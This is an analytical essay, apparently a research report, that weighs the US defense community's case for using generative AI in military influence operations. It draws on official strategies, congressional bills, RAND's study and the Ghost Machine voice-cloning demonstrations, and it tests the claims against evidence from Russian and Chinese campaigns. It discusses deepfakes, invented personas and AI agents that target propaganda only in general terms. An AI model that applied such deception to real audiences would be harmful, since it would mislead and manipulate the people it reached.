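# The US defense community's case for AI-enabled military influence operations

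## The argument and the official documents behind it

Military influence operations are organized efforts by armed forces to affect what foreign people think, feel or do. Each operation consists of many influence activities, which are single deliberate attempts to do this. US forces have run such operations since the First World War, with leaflets, loudspeakers and radio, and more recently with websites and social media accounts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video, came into wide use at the end of 2022. Since then, a number of US defense officials, officers and analysts have argued that the military must use it to influence foreign audiences, mainly because Russia and China already do.

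In military influence operations, "using AI" can mean very different things. A soldier can have a language model translate a leaflet or summarize what people in a foreign city are posting about a US base. A soldier could also use AI to run a persona (an invented online identity that poses as a real person) or make a deepfake (an image, recording or video that shows someone saying or doing something they did not). An AI agent, which carries out a series of steps toward a goal with little human instruction, could in principle run a great many personas at once. Translation is hard to object to, but an argument that justifies it may not justify deepfakes.

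### Who does the work

Most of the military's influence specialists are Army psychological operations soldiers. Many belong to US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters for the military's special operations forces, and regional commanders request them when needed. Their work is officially called military information support operations (MISO), though the units have kept the older name, psychological operations. MISO targets only foreign audiences.

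Outsiders often confuse military information support operations (MISO) with public affairs, military deception and public diplomacy. Suppose US troops are about to land near a foreign port. In a MISO effort, psychological operations soldiers might send the dockworkers messages urging them to stay at home, and the effort succeeds if they do. Public affairs officers would inform reporters, including American ones, about the landing. A military deception team would try to convince the enemy commander that the landing was coming somewhere else, perhaps with dummy boats and false radio traffic, and it succeeds only if the commander acts on something untrue. Public diplomacy, which the State Department leads, is the slower work of explaining US policy to foreign publics.

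Messages also differ in attribution. An attributed message openly names its sponsor, an unattributed one leaves the sponsor out, and some messages name a false sponsor.

In Washington, the official responsible for information operations is the Principal Information Operations Advisor, whose duties Congress set out in law. According to the Department of Defense's *Strategy for Operations in the Information Environment* (2023), the Secretary of Defense gave the title in October 2020 to the Under Secretary for Policy, who then set up a small policy office and a team drawn from the services to support it. The under secretary holds the post in addition to running defense policy in general. Questions that cut across the department go to a board that the under secretary chairs with the under secretary for intelligence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

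A presidential order of September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense (DoD), as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. Many official documents have used the new name since.

### The four premises

Advocates put the case in different ways, but it comes down to four claims:

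1. Rivals use AI-driven propaganda to real effect.
2. AI makes influence work better.
3. The United States is behind.
4. The United States can do this lawfully, without harming itself more than its rivals.

The case depends on all of these claims. If Russia and China use AI well and the US lags, the matter is urgent, but AI is the right remedy only if it improves influence work more than spending the same money on linguists and regional experts would. And if American operations broke the law or lost the country more trust than they gained, the same facts about Russia and China would justify exposing and blocking their propaganda, but not copying it.

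The claim about rivals also covers both use and effect. Russian and Chinese campaigns have used generative AI, but this does not show that they changed anyone's mind, because a government can publish large numbers of machine-written posts that nobody reads.

### The 2023 strategy

The central official document is the 2023 strategy, which Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, signed that July. It covers the information environment, the military's term for the social, psychological, technical and physical factors that shape how people and machines take in and act on information. Forces carry out operations in the information environment (OIE) to inform audiences, influence foreign actors, attack rivals' information and protect their own. MISO is one part of OIE, alongside public affairs, civil affairs, cyberspace operations, electronic warfare, deception and several others.

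The strategy describes China as the "pacing challenge", the competitor against which the department measures itself, and Russia as an "acute threat". The department took much of its evidence from the 2023 annual threat assessment, in which the intelligence community judged that Beijing was using online personas to exploit divisions in American society and was moving closer to Moscow's methods. According to the same assessment, Russia hides its role behind proxy websites and organizations that look like independent news sources.

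The department also cited a handful of cases. After a typhoon stranded travelers at an airport in Osaka in 2018, Chinese media spread the story that China's consulate had rescued them, including the Taiwanese. An investigation found that the Japanese airport authorities had arranged the buses and turned down the consulate's offer. Taiwan's representative in Osaka killed himself while facing heavy online criticism for having done nothing. The second Chinese case is a slower kind of propaganda, in which maps, T-shirts, video games and an animated film show China's claimed boundary in the South China Sea as though it were settled. The department's Russian example is a map that a Kremlin-run outlet in Berlin posted on the day of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. It marked recent airstrikes around the world so that Ukraine looked like one war among many, and it left out Russia's part in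 the bombing of Syria.

These cases only partly support the claim about rivals. They show that China and Russia are active and sometimes skillful, but they are much weaker evidence that the operations have an effect. Osaka is the only Chinese or Russian case with a grave consequence, and the department named who spread the praise for the consulate but not who wrote the posts attacking the diplomat. The department said the Berlin map was meant to start arguments and deflect criticism, but it described no result. The strategy's cases from Iran and North Korea add a faked picture of battle damage and a disguised rocket launch. None of the cases involves generative AI, and all date from before it came into wide use.

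The department called for a "cultural shift" in how it plans operations. Under the old approach, planners chose a target, worked out how to strike it and then, if there was time, thought about what to tell people, which the strategy describes as treating information as an afterthought. Under the new one, a commander starts with the behavior the operation should bring about and plans messages and force movements together from the first day. On this view, a ship's route also sends a message, even if no one makes a public statement about it.

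Four lines of effort follow:

- **People and organizations.** The department wants to train the whole force in the use of information, give specialists a proper career path, and be able to send out teams quickly, reservists included.
- **Programs.** It wants better tools and shared data for understanding the information environment, and for measuring whether an operation worked.
- **Policies and governance.** It wants clearer authorities, regular review and a way of judging the return on what it spends.
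- **Partnerships.** It wants closer work with allies, the State Department, industry and universities, partly because allies know their own languages and regions better than Americans do.

The strategy acknowledges shortcomings that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, had listed in several reports. Its plans to build a workforce, a data infrastructure and a method of assessment imply that the department does not yet have these in good order. This is decent evidence that the US is behind where it wants to be, but the gaps are in training, organization and measurement, and a language model does not fill any of them by itself. The strategy also provides no funding of its own. It left the specific tasks and the offices responsible for them to a later implementation plan, and it warned that meeting commanders' demands for more capability would require setting priorities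 or "offsets", which means cuts elsewhere.

The strategy's safeguard for Americans is in its governance line, where the department promised a "rigorous risk management process" for the chance that people in the US will see material intended exclusively for foreign audiences. The department promised only to manage this risk, since it could hardly have removed it. A few paragraphs later it observes that the information environment "knows few boundaries", and a reader in Manila can easily share a post with readers in San Diego. In the same pages, the department commits to operations that are legally sound and ethically acceptable. That commitment is a statement of intent, and doesn't show that the US can conduct such operations lawfully and without hurting itself.

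The strategy barely mentions AI. The words "artificial intelligence" occur once in its text, including the glossary, in the name of the Office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, one of several offices that are supposed to cooperate. Its other remarks on technology are general. It says that rivals are pursuing "emerging technologies", some of which raise legal and policy problems, and that the department will develop and test new technologies of its own. A passage from the threat assessment forecasts that foreign states' abuse of digital technology will become more automated and more targeted. The strategy does not mention deepfakes or language models, and it mentions personas only as something Beijing uses.

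The link between this strategy and generative AI came from press coverage. An advocate can fairly cite the document to support the view that the military should compete harder in the information environment, but it neither endorses nor rules out AI personas or deepfakes.

### What has followed

Later national strategies add little on this point. The National Security Strategy of 2025 sets the defensive aim of protecting the country from foreign threats, including destructive propaganda and influence operations. The four priorities of the January 2026 National Defense Strategy are defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to carry more of the burden and rebuilding the defense industry. An advocate can fit influence operations under deterring China, but none of the four priorities is specifically about information.

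The White House also has a Director of Cognitive Advantage. The title draws on the newer term "cognitive warfare", which roughly means fighting over how people perceive and decide. The post shows that someone near the president takes the idea seriously. A White House adviser can push the Pentagon, but the post does not by itself give psychological operations units new authority or money.

Congress has been more specific. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy and authorizes spending. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a bill and attach a report explaining it. Only the final act is law, but the Pentagon usually does what a committee's report asks and answers to the committee for doing so.

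In its report on the fiscal year 2026 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Pentagon and the services were unclear about what cognitive warfare is. HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare* summarized the finding as a lack of "strategic clarity". A news column on the website Station HYPO quoted more of the report, in which the committee wanted the department to define cognitive warfare, explain how the definition relates to information warfare, psychological operations and MISO, and say which Pentagon organizations are responsible for waging it. The answer would be due before March 31 if the request stayed in the final legislation.

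The committee's demand for a definition of cognitive warfare is well documented, but it is unclear whether that demand became law. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*. SamSearch's *Department of War Establishes Framework for Cognitive Warfare Practices* reports that the act requires the department to define the term. SamSearch is a commercial service that looks for likely government contracts, so its page is weak evidence of what a statute requires. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the act's cyber and AI provisions lists nothing on cognitive warfare, though it covers only selected provisions and may have left the requirement out.

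The AI provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes are general, and none is about persuading foreigners. The act requires a common framework for assessing the AI models that the department buys or builds, including whether they comply with its ethical principles for AI, and a security policy that covers tampering with training data and tricks that bypass a model's rules. It bans systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for research and for purposes such as counterterrorism. These rules would apply to a psychological operations unit that bought a language model, as they would to any other buyer in the department.

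The committee complained about confusion over a word, which is a different problem from a shortage of AI. The confusion is a real handicap, because a force cannot train people for a mission it cannot describe. But HSToday's headline puts the Pentagon behind China, and advocates can use it to support the claim that the US lags.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 come much closer to the advocates' case. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Armed Services Committee reported to the Senate on June 15, 2026, has a section titled "Development of cognitive warfare strategy". Another section would give the Secretary of Defense 270 days to report on emerging technologies that could support the department's own cognitive warfare. Unlike the 2023 strategy, this section names the technologies: AI and machine learning tools, "synthetic media generation", software for analyzing narratives, and "neuroscience-based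 influence technologies". The secretary would also have to assess what China, Russia and US allies are doing with them, and how companies, universities and partner countries could help the department field them faster.

That list is heavily one-sided. It covers what rivals are doing and how the US could speed up. It does not expressly require evidence that synthetic media persuades anyone, and it does not mention the law or what happens when Americans see the product. The secretary may add "other matters", so the report could cover these topics, but it would not have to.

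By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which sets out the part of the bill written by its subcommittee on intelligence and special operations, contains no cognitive warfare provision. The one section with "cognitive" in its title would have SOCOM run brain training for its own troops. Another would repeal as outdated a requirement for a briefing on how the department plans to deter and counter adversaries in the information environment.

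Cammack (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a strategy for countering foreign influence in the "cognitive domain", especially influence directed at service members and their families. A second Cammack amendment, also titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an Office of Cognitive Security inside the Pentagon. Both proposals are defensive, and neither was guaranteed a vote, because the House Rules Committee decides which submitted amendments the House may vote on.

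The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two chambers' texts, which were still separate in mid-October. Congress was still deciding what to include in the bill in early December, so the Senate's cognitive warfare sections remain a committee's proposal. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

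### Is there a "cognitive domain"?

The demand for a definition reflects a disagreement inside the military. US forces are organized by the domains in which they fight: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Doctrine treats information as a "joint function" rather than a domain, meaning a kind of task that is part of every operation in every domain, as intelligence is. The 2023 strategy keeps to this scheme. It uses the word "cognitive" only once, in a glossary entry on how commanders and their staffs devise a campaign.

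Those who want to recognize a cognitive domain of warfare argue that wars end when people decide to stop fighting, so all other military action ultimately aims to influence the mind. They add that China's military already treats the mind as a separate field of combat, and that militaries tend to train for, staff and fund the domains they formally recognize.

Critics argue that perception is not a place that forces can maneuver in or hold. Every bomb, ship and speech affects it, so a domain defined by those effects would include everything. They also worry that if perception has its own specialists and headquarters, ordinary commanders may conclude that influencing it is somebody else's job, a habit the 2023 strategy was meant to break.

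Domain status matters in practice because it can affect budgets. Cyberspace has its own command, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 act told that command to set up its own planning and budget processes for its mission force and barred the department from spending money to change its commander's authorities. The Senate's 2027 bill would have a Principal Cyber Advisor review the services' cyber budgets each year and certify whether they are adequate. The same passage mentions the Principal Information Operations Advisor only as someone the cyber advisor should coordinate with. An officer who thinks influence work is underfunded could conclude from these provisions that domain status might bring it more money.

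The definition also affects who has authority over cognitive warfare. If cognitive warfare is MISO under a newer name, psychological operations troops and SOCOM are already responsible for it, and the existing MISO rules apply, including the restriction to foreign audiences. A broader definition that included cyber operations, deception and neuroscience would bring in other organizations with their own claims to authority, and someone would have to decide whose rules govern a given message. A definition that also covered defense, as Cammack's proposals do, would give the military a mission concerning what American soldiers and their families see and believe. The promise to keep foreign-directed messages away from Americans was not made with that mission in mind.

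## What interviewed experts and practitioners say AI would add

In July 2025, the nonprofit research organization RAND published a report on how the Pentagon should buy generative AI for influence work, along with a summary, *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops new capabilities for irregular warfare, sponsored the work, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025), a news article that quotes the longer report at length. RAND's researchers interviewed 18 experts from DoD, private companies and government research organizations. They also held a workshop with 24 people from the department's influence organizations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends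 Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* (2025).

Interviews and workshops are a good way to learn what a workforce lacks, because psychological operations soldiers know how long translations take and which tools never arrived. The study also shows that people who do influence work expect AI to improve it. But the researchers did not send AI-written and human-written messages to foreign audiences and compare the results, so the study cannot show whether they are right. RAND also set out to learn how the department should acquire generative AI, and so presumed that the department should acquire it.

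### What the experts want it for

The researchers sort the work into three sets of tasks taken from the Joint Chiefs' 2022 doctrine on information. The first is understanding an audience. Software would read far more than a small team can and help it work out who matters in a place and what they might do. The longer report, as quoted by The Sociable, describes a hypothetical dashboard that would merge social media posts, television news, blogs and academic articles with intelligence and reports from units in the field. An officer could check how people near a port are discussing a coming exercise before deciding whether to say anything about it.

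AI would also help to plan operations, draft messages and test them. The study suggests a chatbot that draws on public information and plays the part of the target audience, so that a team can try a message on it first. This would be quick, and it might catch a clumsy phrase or an unintended insult. But the real audience could react differently, so someone would have to compare the chatbot's answers with those of real dockworkers or conscripts before a commander could rely on it.

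The last set of tasks is delivering messages and judging whether they worked. Planners distinguish measures of performance, such as how many people saw a post, from measures of effectiveness, such as how many dockworkers stayed home. According to RAND's longer report, planners typically want to change behavior and not just attitudes, and results often lag. Software can count views and sort comments in seconds, but it is much less help in working out whether the dockworkers stayed home because of the message or because they saw warships in the harbor.

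Many of the uses the experts want are mundane. They want near-real-time translation of radio calls between ships, quick translation of equipment manuals that run to hundreds of pages in French, German or Korean, and tools that let a small team design a leaflet on a laptop without an internet connection. But they also want to tailor messages to the associates of individual terrorist fighters, and to clone an enemy commander's voice to talk his troops into surrendering.

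RAND makes the modest claim that generative AI mostly lets influence specialists do more of what they can already do, such as writing messages, studying audiences and running social media campaigns, faster and perhaps better. It calls the technology "a tool, not the answer". The technology's value therefore depends on how skilled those specialists are, and RAND cites a 2023 Government Accountability Office finding that the Defense Department lacks the resources to train its people for the information environment. The summary also assumes that higher-quality content brings more influence, which an advocate would need to demonstrate.

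### Ghost Machine

RAND cites Ghost Machine, the Army's voice-cloning program, as its example of a tool made specifically for influence work, and says it enables operators to deceive enemy soldiers by mimicry. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) describes it more modestly, as something instructors use to show students what cheap technology can do. An instructor who went by Achilles demonstrated it in April 2024 at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. He had helped start the project after going through a program that trains special operations soldiers in software design. One contractor built the tool in about six weeks from commercial AI models and a free interface, and it runs on a gaming laptop. Achilles said that with powerful hardware, 30 seconds to a minute of recorded speech is enough for a very good copy.

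In one demonstration, an invented Chinese commander ordered his troops to surrender. Achilles could not say whether the automatic Chinese translation was accurate, but he is a native Spanish speaker and thought the Spanish translation was good. The voice he called perfect belonged to a man who plays a podcaster in a training exercise, and the instructors have gigabytes of his speech. A real enemy commander may be much harder to record. The sound must also reach the enemy, and another instructor was teaching students to hang loudspeakers from drones, including one he had built from car parts for $40.

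Ghost Machine does not fit well with the claim that AI only multiplies existing abilities, because it gives soldiers a new one. Armies have broadcast the voices of defectors and collaborators since at least the Second World War, and in the 2010s American special operations troops broadcast messages from relatives of fighters under the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, urging the fighters to desert. But each speaker had to be present and willing. With a cloned voice, soldiers can make someone appear to say things that person would never agree to say. Nextgov reported training and demonstrations with the tool but did not indicate that US forces had used it on a real enemy.

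### Obstacles, and what has changed since

RAND warned that models output false claims and that the hardware to run them is expensive. Units can't simply keep their training data in a commercial cloud, and AI models have weaknesses that ordinary security checks may miss. The longer report adds that mistakes are more serious at greater scale, and that a bad decision could reach the wrong audience, undercut another national objective, harm civilians or damage American credibility.

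RAND mainly criticized how the work was organized. It found little investment, no shared plan for generative AI in influence work, unclear authorities, and separate units buying their own tools on yearly contracts. It recommended that the Principal Information Operations Advisor have the policy office coordinate these units, and that the services and SOCOM prioritize buying generative AI. It also recommended that a central office supply general tools such as ChatGPT, while units that need specialized tools such as Ghost Machine get their own. RAND also wanted more training and guidelines for AI-generated output. It did not compare US purchasing and training with Russia's or China's, so these problems, like the gaps in the 2023 strategy, show only that the US is falling short of its own needs.

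The department has since made the central purchase on a large scale. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal through which military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models. The portal opened with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the addition of the other two models in August 2026. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that by September 2026, 1.7 million of roughly 3 million people had used the portal, half a million of them almost daily. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure that is hard to reconcile with the first. Either figure makes it difficult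 to argue that the department as a whole is not adopting AI.

Influence specialists have gained less from this than the totals suggest. Officials expected ChatGPT on the portal to help with unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including the kind of drafting and summarizing that psychological operations soldiers also do. But teams without a connection can't use it, and as of September the department was still planning to bring the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, also told Harper's conference audience that the department lacked enough computing capacity, a shortage RAND had warned about.

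The Army has also reworked its psychological operations training program, and 44 students finished the first class in April 2026, according to *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was starting a cognitive warfare initiative that same month. The plan that RAND found missing may still not exist, since the Senate committee saw a need to propose a cognitive warfare strategy in June.

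### Speed

Practitioners who write about their work complain most vividly about waiting for approval. Colonel John Wilcox, a civil affairs officer, and Major Ryan Walters, a psychological operations officer, open *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) with a scene in which an operator has a truthful exposé of foreign meddling ready to post but has waited more than 72 hours for permission. Meanwhile, three million people have watched a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime, and riots are about to start. The scene has no place, date or source, so it is an illustration rather than a documented case.

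They argue that rivals can act within minutes while American approvals take weeks, partly because the department runs messages through a legal review designed for airstrikes. They blame much of the delay on "phantom doctrine", rules that staff officers follow out of habit although no policy requires them. They argue that commanders should set limits in advance and let specialists act freely within them, and that the approval process should treat doing nothing as a bigger risk than acting imperfectly.

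A language model could not have helped the operator in the basement scene, because the exposé was already finished and he was waiting for permission. Suppose a message takes two days to draft and ten to approve. Software that drafts it in a minute shortens the whole process from twelve days to about ten, and if every team starts drafting that quickly, the reviewers' queue gets longer. In *Automating OIE with Large Language Models*, the officers Sferrella, Conger and Masick write that a standard operation takes months and that bureaucracy makes it virtually impossible to complete one within 24 hours. They propose to save time by having AI generate the content while a person checks its quality. Their proposal has the same limitation, because it shortens only the part of those months spent on writing.

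AI might save more time at the beginning. Wilcox and Walters want software that knows enough history and culture to identify a hostile story before it spreads. If the operator's unit had noticed the deepfake while it was still on a fringe Telegram channel, the lawyers could have started work sooner. But the essay doesn't report any test of such software.

Like SamSearch, Wilcox and Walters state that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires a definition of cognitive warfare. They add that it also requires an assessment of "narrative intelligence".

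Drafting is the bottleneck for some teams. Major Austin Coombs, a psychological operations officer who was studying generative AI for an Army training battalion, made this case in 2024 for West Point's Modern War Institute. Regional commands and embassies ask for psychological operations soldiers, so detachments split into small groups that must each cover a large area. Coombs argued that AI would let a few people produce material for several audiences. He also wanted it to simulate how audiences would react, but conceded that this may not replace an experienced team's judgment. He reported no trial of either use, but teams are short enough of people that saving time on routine work would be valuable even if the messages were no more persuasive than before.

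### Targeting and timing

In *Channeling Augustus*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Yayboke argues that whom a message reaches and when matter as much as what a machine can write, which is the focus of most discussion of AI and propaganda. Countries increasingly have their own internets, with different platforms, search engines and censors, so an American team may not know which sites people in a Russian or Chinese city read.

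He would give this problem to a group of AI agents. Some would search for local sources, using whichever language model and search engine suited the country, and keep an up-to-date list for people to check. Other agents would collect and filter material from the approved sources and alert a commander to sudden shifts in what people were discussing. They could also write messages and suggest when and where to release them.

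The division of labor is reasonable, and the early steps resemble the media monitoring that analysts already do. But Yayboke reports no operation in which agents chose a better audience or moment than people would have. It is also easier to find out what people in a censored country read than to get a message to them. Yayboke would ban domestic use, forbid content that encourages harm to civilians, and put people in control at several points. Those human checks would take time, which complicates the case for speed.

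Military schools have begun to make similar recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), from the Joint Special Operations University, urges special operations forces to add AI to their doctrine, including real-time analysis of public sentiment and ways to respond to deepfakes.

The threat from others' deepfakes gets more attention than whether American forces should make their own. Littell (2019) wrote about weaponized deepfakes in *Don’t Believe Your Eyes (or Ears)*, published on the national security site War on the Rocks three years before generative AI came into wide use. Yet there has been little open debate about American use of them, according to another article for the Modern War Institute. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal and security policy site, argues that democracies should largely avoid deepfakes because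 they may make a government's later, true statements harder to believe.

Eerhart, who works in psychological operations, concludes from the war in Afghanistan that military information operations can themselves do harm. He wants them narrowly focused, tied to non-military efforts and insulated from strategic backlash. His conclusion is about influence work in general, but if he is right, it may sometimes be a mistake to use AI to help small teams cover more ground, as Coombs wants.

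### Money and authority

The Information Professionals Association, a professional body for people in influence work, makes the most ambitious proposals in its white paper *America is Being Out-Gunned in Cognitive Warfare* (2025). Its contributors want more money for specialists across the services and for AI tools that analyze audiences and produce and distribute media. They say the US can outdo its rivals through precision and "ethical deployment" of technology. In the same section, they list deepfake production among the useful things companies now do faster, without saying when it would be ethical.

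They also propose "approval by default". Agencies would have a fixed period to review a proposed operation, coordinated by the National Security Council, and the operation would go ahead unless someone objected by the deadline. Separately, officials could approve a whole campaign in advance and leave individual messages to the people running it. The contributors' model is the first Trump administration's policy on offensive cyber operations, which they say cut decision times from months to days, though they cite no source for this.

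A deadline has some merit, because without one an official can block an operation by ignoring it and never give a reason. Under this proposal, the State Department could still stop a message by objecting. But silence can mean either that a reviewer agreed or that the reviewer never got to the request. Generative AI makes unread requests more likely, because units that can draft ten times as many messages can also submit ten times as many requests. A review office that didn't grow would let more of them through unread.

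### Who spends more?

To support its request for money, the white paper states that Russia and Iran each invest an estimated twice as much as the US in cognitive warfare, and that China is believed to spend ten times more. The contributors call these figures conservative.

The notes don't support this claim. Those for Russia and China both cite a 2022 DebunkEU.org article whose title puts the Kremlin's spending on disinformation and propaganda at 1.5 billion a year. Iran has no note, and the paper gives no figure for American spending, so readers can't check a ratio. Both notes give an access date of September 2022, while all the other web access dates in the paper are in April or May 2025, so the claim may well have come from an older document.

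It is also unclear what the contributors counted. They say the estimates cover openly attributed media, such as China's international television network, and leave out secret operations. The nearest American equivalent is Voice of America, a civilian broadcaster. Even if China outspends the US on international television, we can infer very little from that about whether SOCOM has enough money for psychological operations.

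In their later essay, Wilcox and Walters repeat the white paper's tenfold figure for China but write that Russia and Iran spend roughly double the American amount "relative to their GDPs". The white paper's claim was that Russia spends twice as many dollars as the US. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, so twice the share of GDP comes to less than a fifth of the dollars.

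Neither version is evidence that the US is behind. China may spend far more, given the size of its state media, but a fair comparison would have to treat broadcasters and military units separately, with a published figure and year for each country. It would still not show how effective the spending was.

### The authors' interests

Some advocates may profit if the military takes their advice. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, as his CSIS biography discloses. The white paper lists 14 contributors but no current employer for any of them, so readers can't tell who might sell the services it recommends. It gives past government posts for two, Austin Branch and Joel Tyler. One of its headings is "Innovative American companies can do this". The defense contractor Leidos has promoted its views on AI and influence more openly, in a sponsored Defense One interview (2026) with its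 executive Andrew Hallman, a 33-year CIA veteran.

Serving officers have a different kind of interest. Wilcox and Walters ask for new courses and a new class of technical specialists in psychological operations, Walters's own branch. RAND's sponsor exists to develop tools for irregular warfare.

An author's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, because the author had a motive to choose favorable evidence and not to examine it closely, but the stake does not make the claim false. People who know how influence work goes wrong have usually done it for a living, and many still do. If readers dismissed everyone with a stake, they would lose Coombs's account of overstretched teams and most of what RAND's interviewees know. The spending comparison fails because of its notes and its missing American figure, and it would fail whoever had written it.

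## What observed campaigns and persuasion experiments show

Propaganda can be judged by its output, its reach, and its effects on opinion and behavior, and it can succeed on one measure and fail on the next. Output is what a unit publishes, such as ten thousand posts, and reach is how many foreigners see it. Opinion changes only if some of those people then think differently, and behavior changes only if they act differently, as when dockworkers stay home. Each result is harder to measure than the one before it. Most of the numbers that circulate about Russian and Chinese campaigns count accounts, articles or websites, which are measures of output, and few people doubt that generative AI raises output.

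RAND's 2025 summary cited Russia's Doppelgänger and China's Spamouflage campaigns as evidence that rivals already use generative AI for influence. It got a basic fact about each campaign wrong, and with those errors corrected, AI appears to have played a smaller part in both.

### Doppelgänger

The research group EU DisinfoLab exposed the Russian campaign Doppelgänger on September 27, 2022, when *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) described clones of at least 17 news outlets, including Bild and The Guardian. RAND, citing US Cyber Command, dated the exposure to September 2024. The later date may come from the US Justice Department, which announced that month that it was seizing 32 of the campaign's web domains, according to Diálogo Américas' *Russian disinformation campaign creates climate of chaos, say experts*. The difference matters because Russian contractors had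 built the campaign, and researchers had caught it, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Links spread by the Doppelgänger campaign could lead to a site that looked exactly like the Washington Post's. The operators had planted one article there, and the links to other stories led to the real newspaper. They used fake accounts to post the links in comments and also bought ads on Meta's platforms. CheckFirst investigated the ads in *Influence by Design* (2025). AI generated some of the ad content, according to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), which draws on Justice Department documents.

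In 2024 an anonymous source gave journalists about 3,000 files from the main contractor, Moscow's Social Design Agency. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the files and discussed them in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He found only one documented use of AI, a June 2023 memo telling staff to run memes through ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. Rid assumed that staff also used AI for some text, though this is hard to prove. But the irregular timing of their posts and screenshots suggested that people were doing the work by hand.

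The campaign's reach was poor. EU DisinfoLab's director said on the day of the exposure that public data raised doubts about its success, and a year later Meta's investigators still saw little sign that real users were spreading its websites on Meta's platform. Rid called the engagement figures unimpressive. The agency's staff had press coverage to show the Kremlin instead. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about their work, and a promotional video for the presidential administration boasted of the exposure in its first sentence. Rid concluded that anxious Western coverage had given the campaign its biggest boost. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia's Lund University study of more than 3,000 leaked files, also found that some Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact.

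The agency also set itself targets for changing opinion, but these could not have measured its influence. According to Jukes, in *'Engineering Human Souls'*, the targets were for the far-right AfD to poll at 20% in Germany and for Marine Le Pen's National Rally to do the same in France. The National Rally won 33% in the first round of the 2024 parliamentary election, well above the target, but French voters had plenty of their own reasons to support it.

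More recent leaks show heavier use of AI. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) draws on hacked correspondence to describe a team of hundreds in which designers make deepfakes and strategists use AI to identify each country's most sensitive issues. Lyndell judged that the team had failed more often than it had succeeded.

One apparent success was a false story from November 2023 that linked Ukraine's president to the purchase of luxury yachts. It ran in a Russian tabloid and on DC Weekly, a fake American news site, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted it. Within weeks JD Vance, then a senator, was asking on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that a Ukrainian minister could buy a bigger yacht. The story's reach was remarkable, but the evidence that it changed opinions is much weaker, since Vance already opposed aid to Ukraine and Congress approved a large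 new package the following April. It is also unclear who was responsible for the story's success. The Social Design Agency filed the reposts in a folder for the Kremlin, but Rid had found that it habitually claimed successes without good evidence, and he doubted that the yacht theme was Russian in origin.

DC Weekly's founder, the former US Marine John Mark Dougan, is better known for a separate operation, Storm-1516. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, described it as one of Russia's most effective disinformation campaigns and reported that a Russian think tank with government ties had paid Dougan. Storm-1516 would be a better Russian example for advocates than Doppelgänger.

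DC Weekly is also the subject of the best field study of what AI does for a propagandist. Wack and colleagues (PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared the site before and after it began using a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles in September 2023. Its output more than doubled, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed articles from both periods to several hundred Americans, who found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the older ones. This supports RAND's description of AI as a way to do more of the same work. But the survey participants had agreed to read the articles, so the study does not show how many readers the extra articles found.

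### Spamouflage

Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) linked Spamouflage to 15 accounts on X, one on TikTok and a fake news outlet called Harlan Report. RAND mistakenly credited Graphika, an analytics firm, with discovering that Spamouflage was behind nearly 5,000 fake accounts posing as American voters. That number almost certainly comes from Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023), which announced the removal of 4,789 Facebook accounts that operated from China and posed as Americans. Meta did not attribute them to Spamouflage. It had removed thousands of other accounts in a separate case three months earlier, which may have added to the confusion (Morris, 2023, *Meta says it disrupted a massive disinformation campaign from China*).

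The operators of the 4,789 accounts copied posts by real American politicians from X to Facebook, sometimes leaving in the "RT" that marks a retweet, so the accounts are a poor example of generative AI use. Meta removed the accounts before they gained any engagement from real communities.

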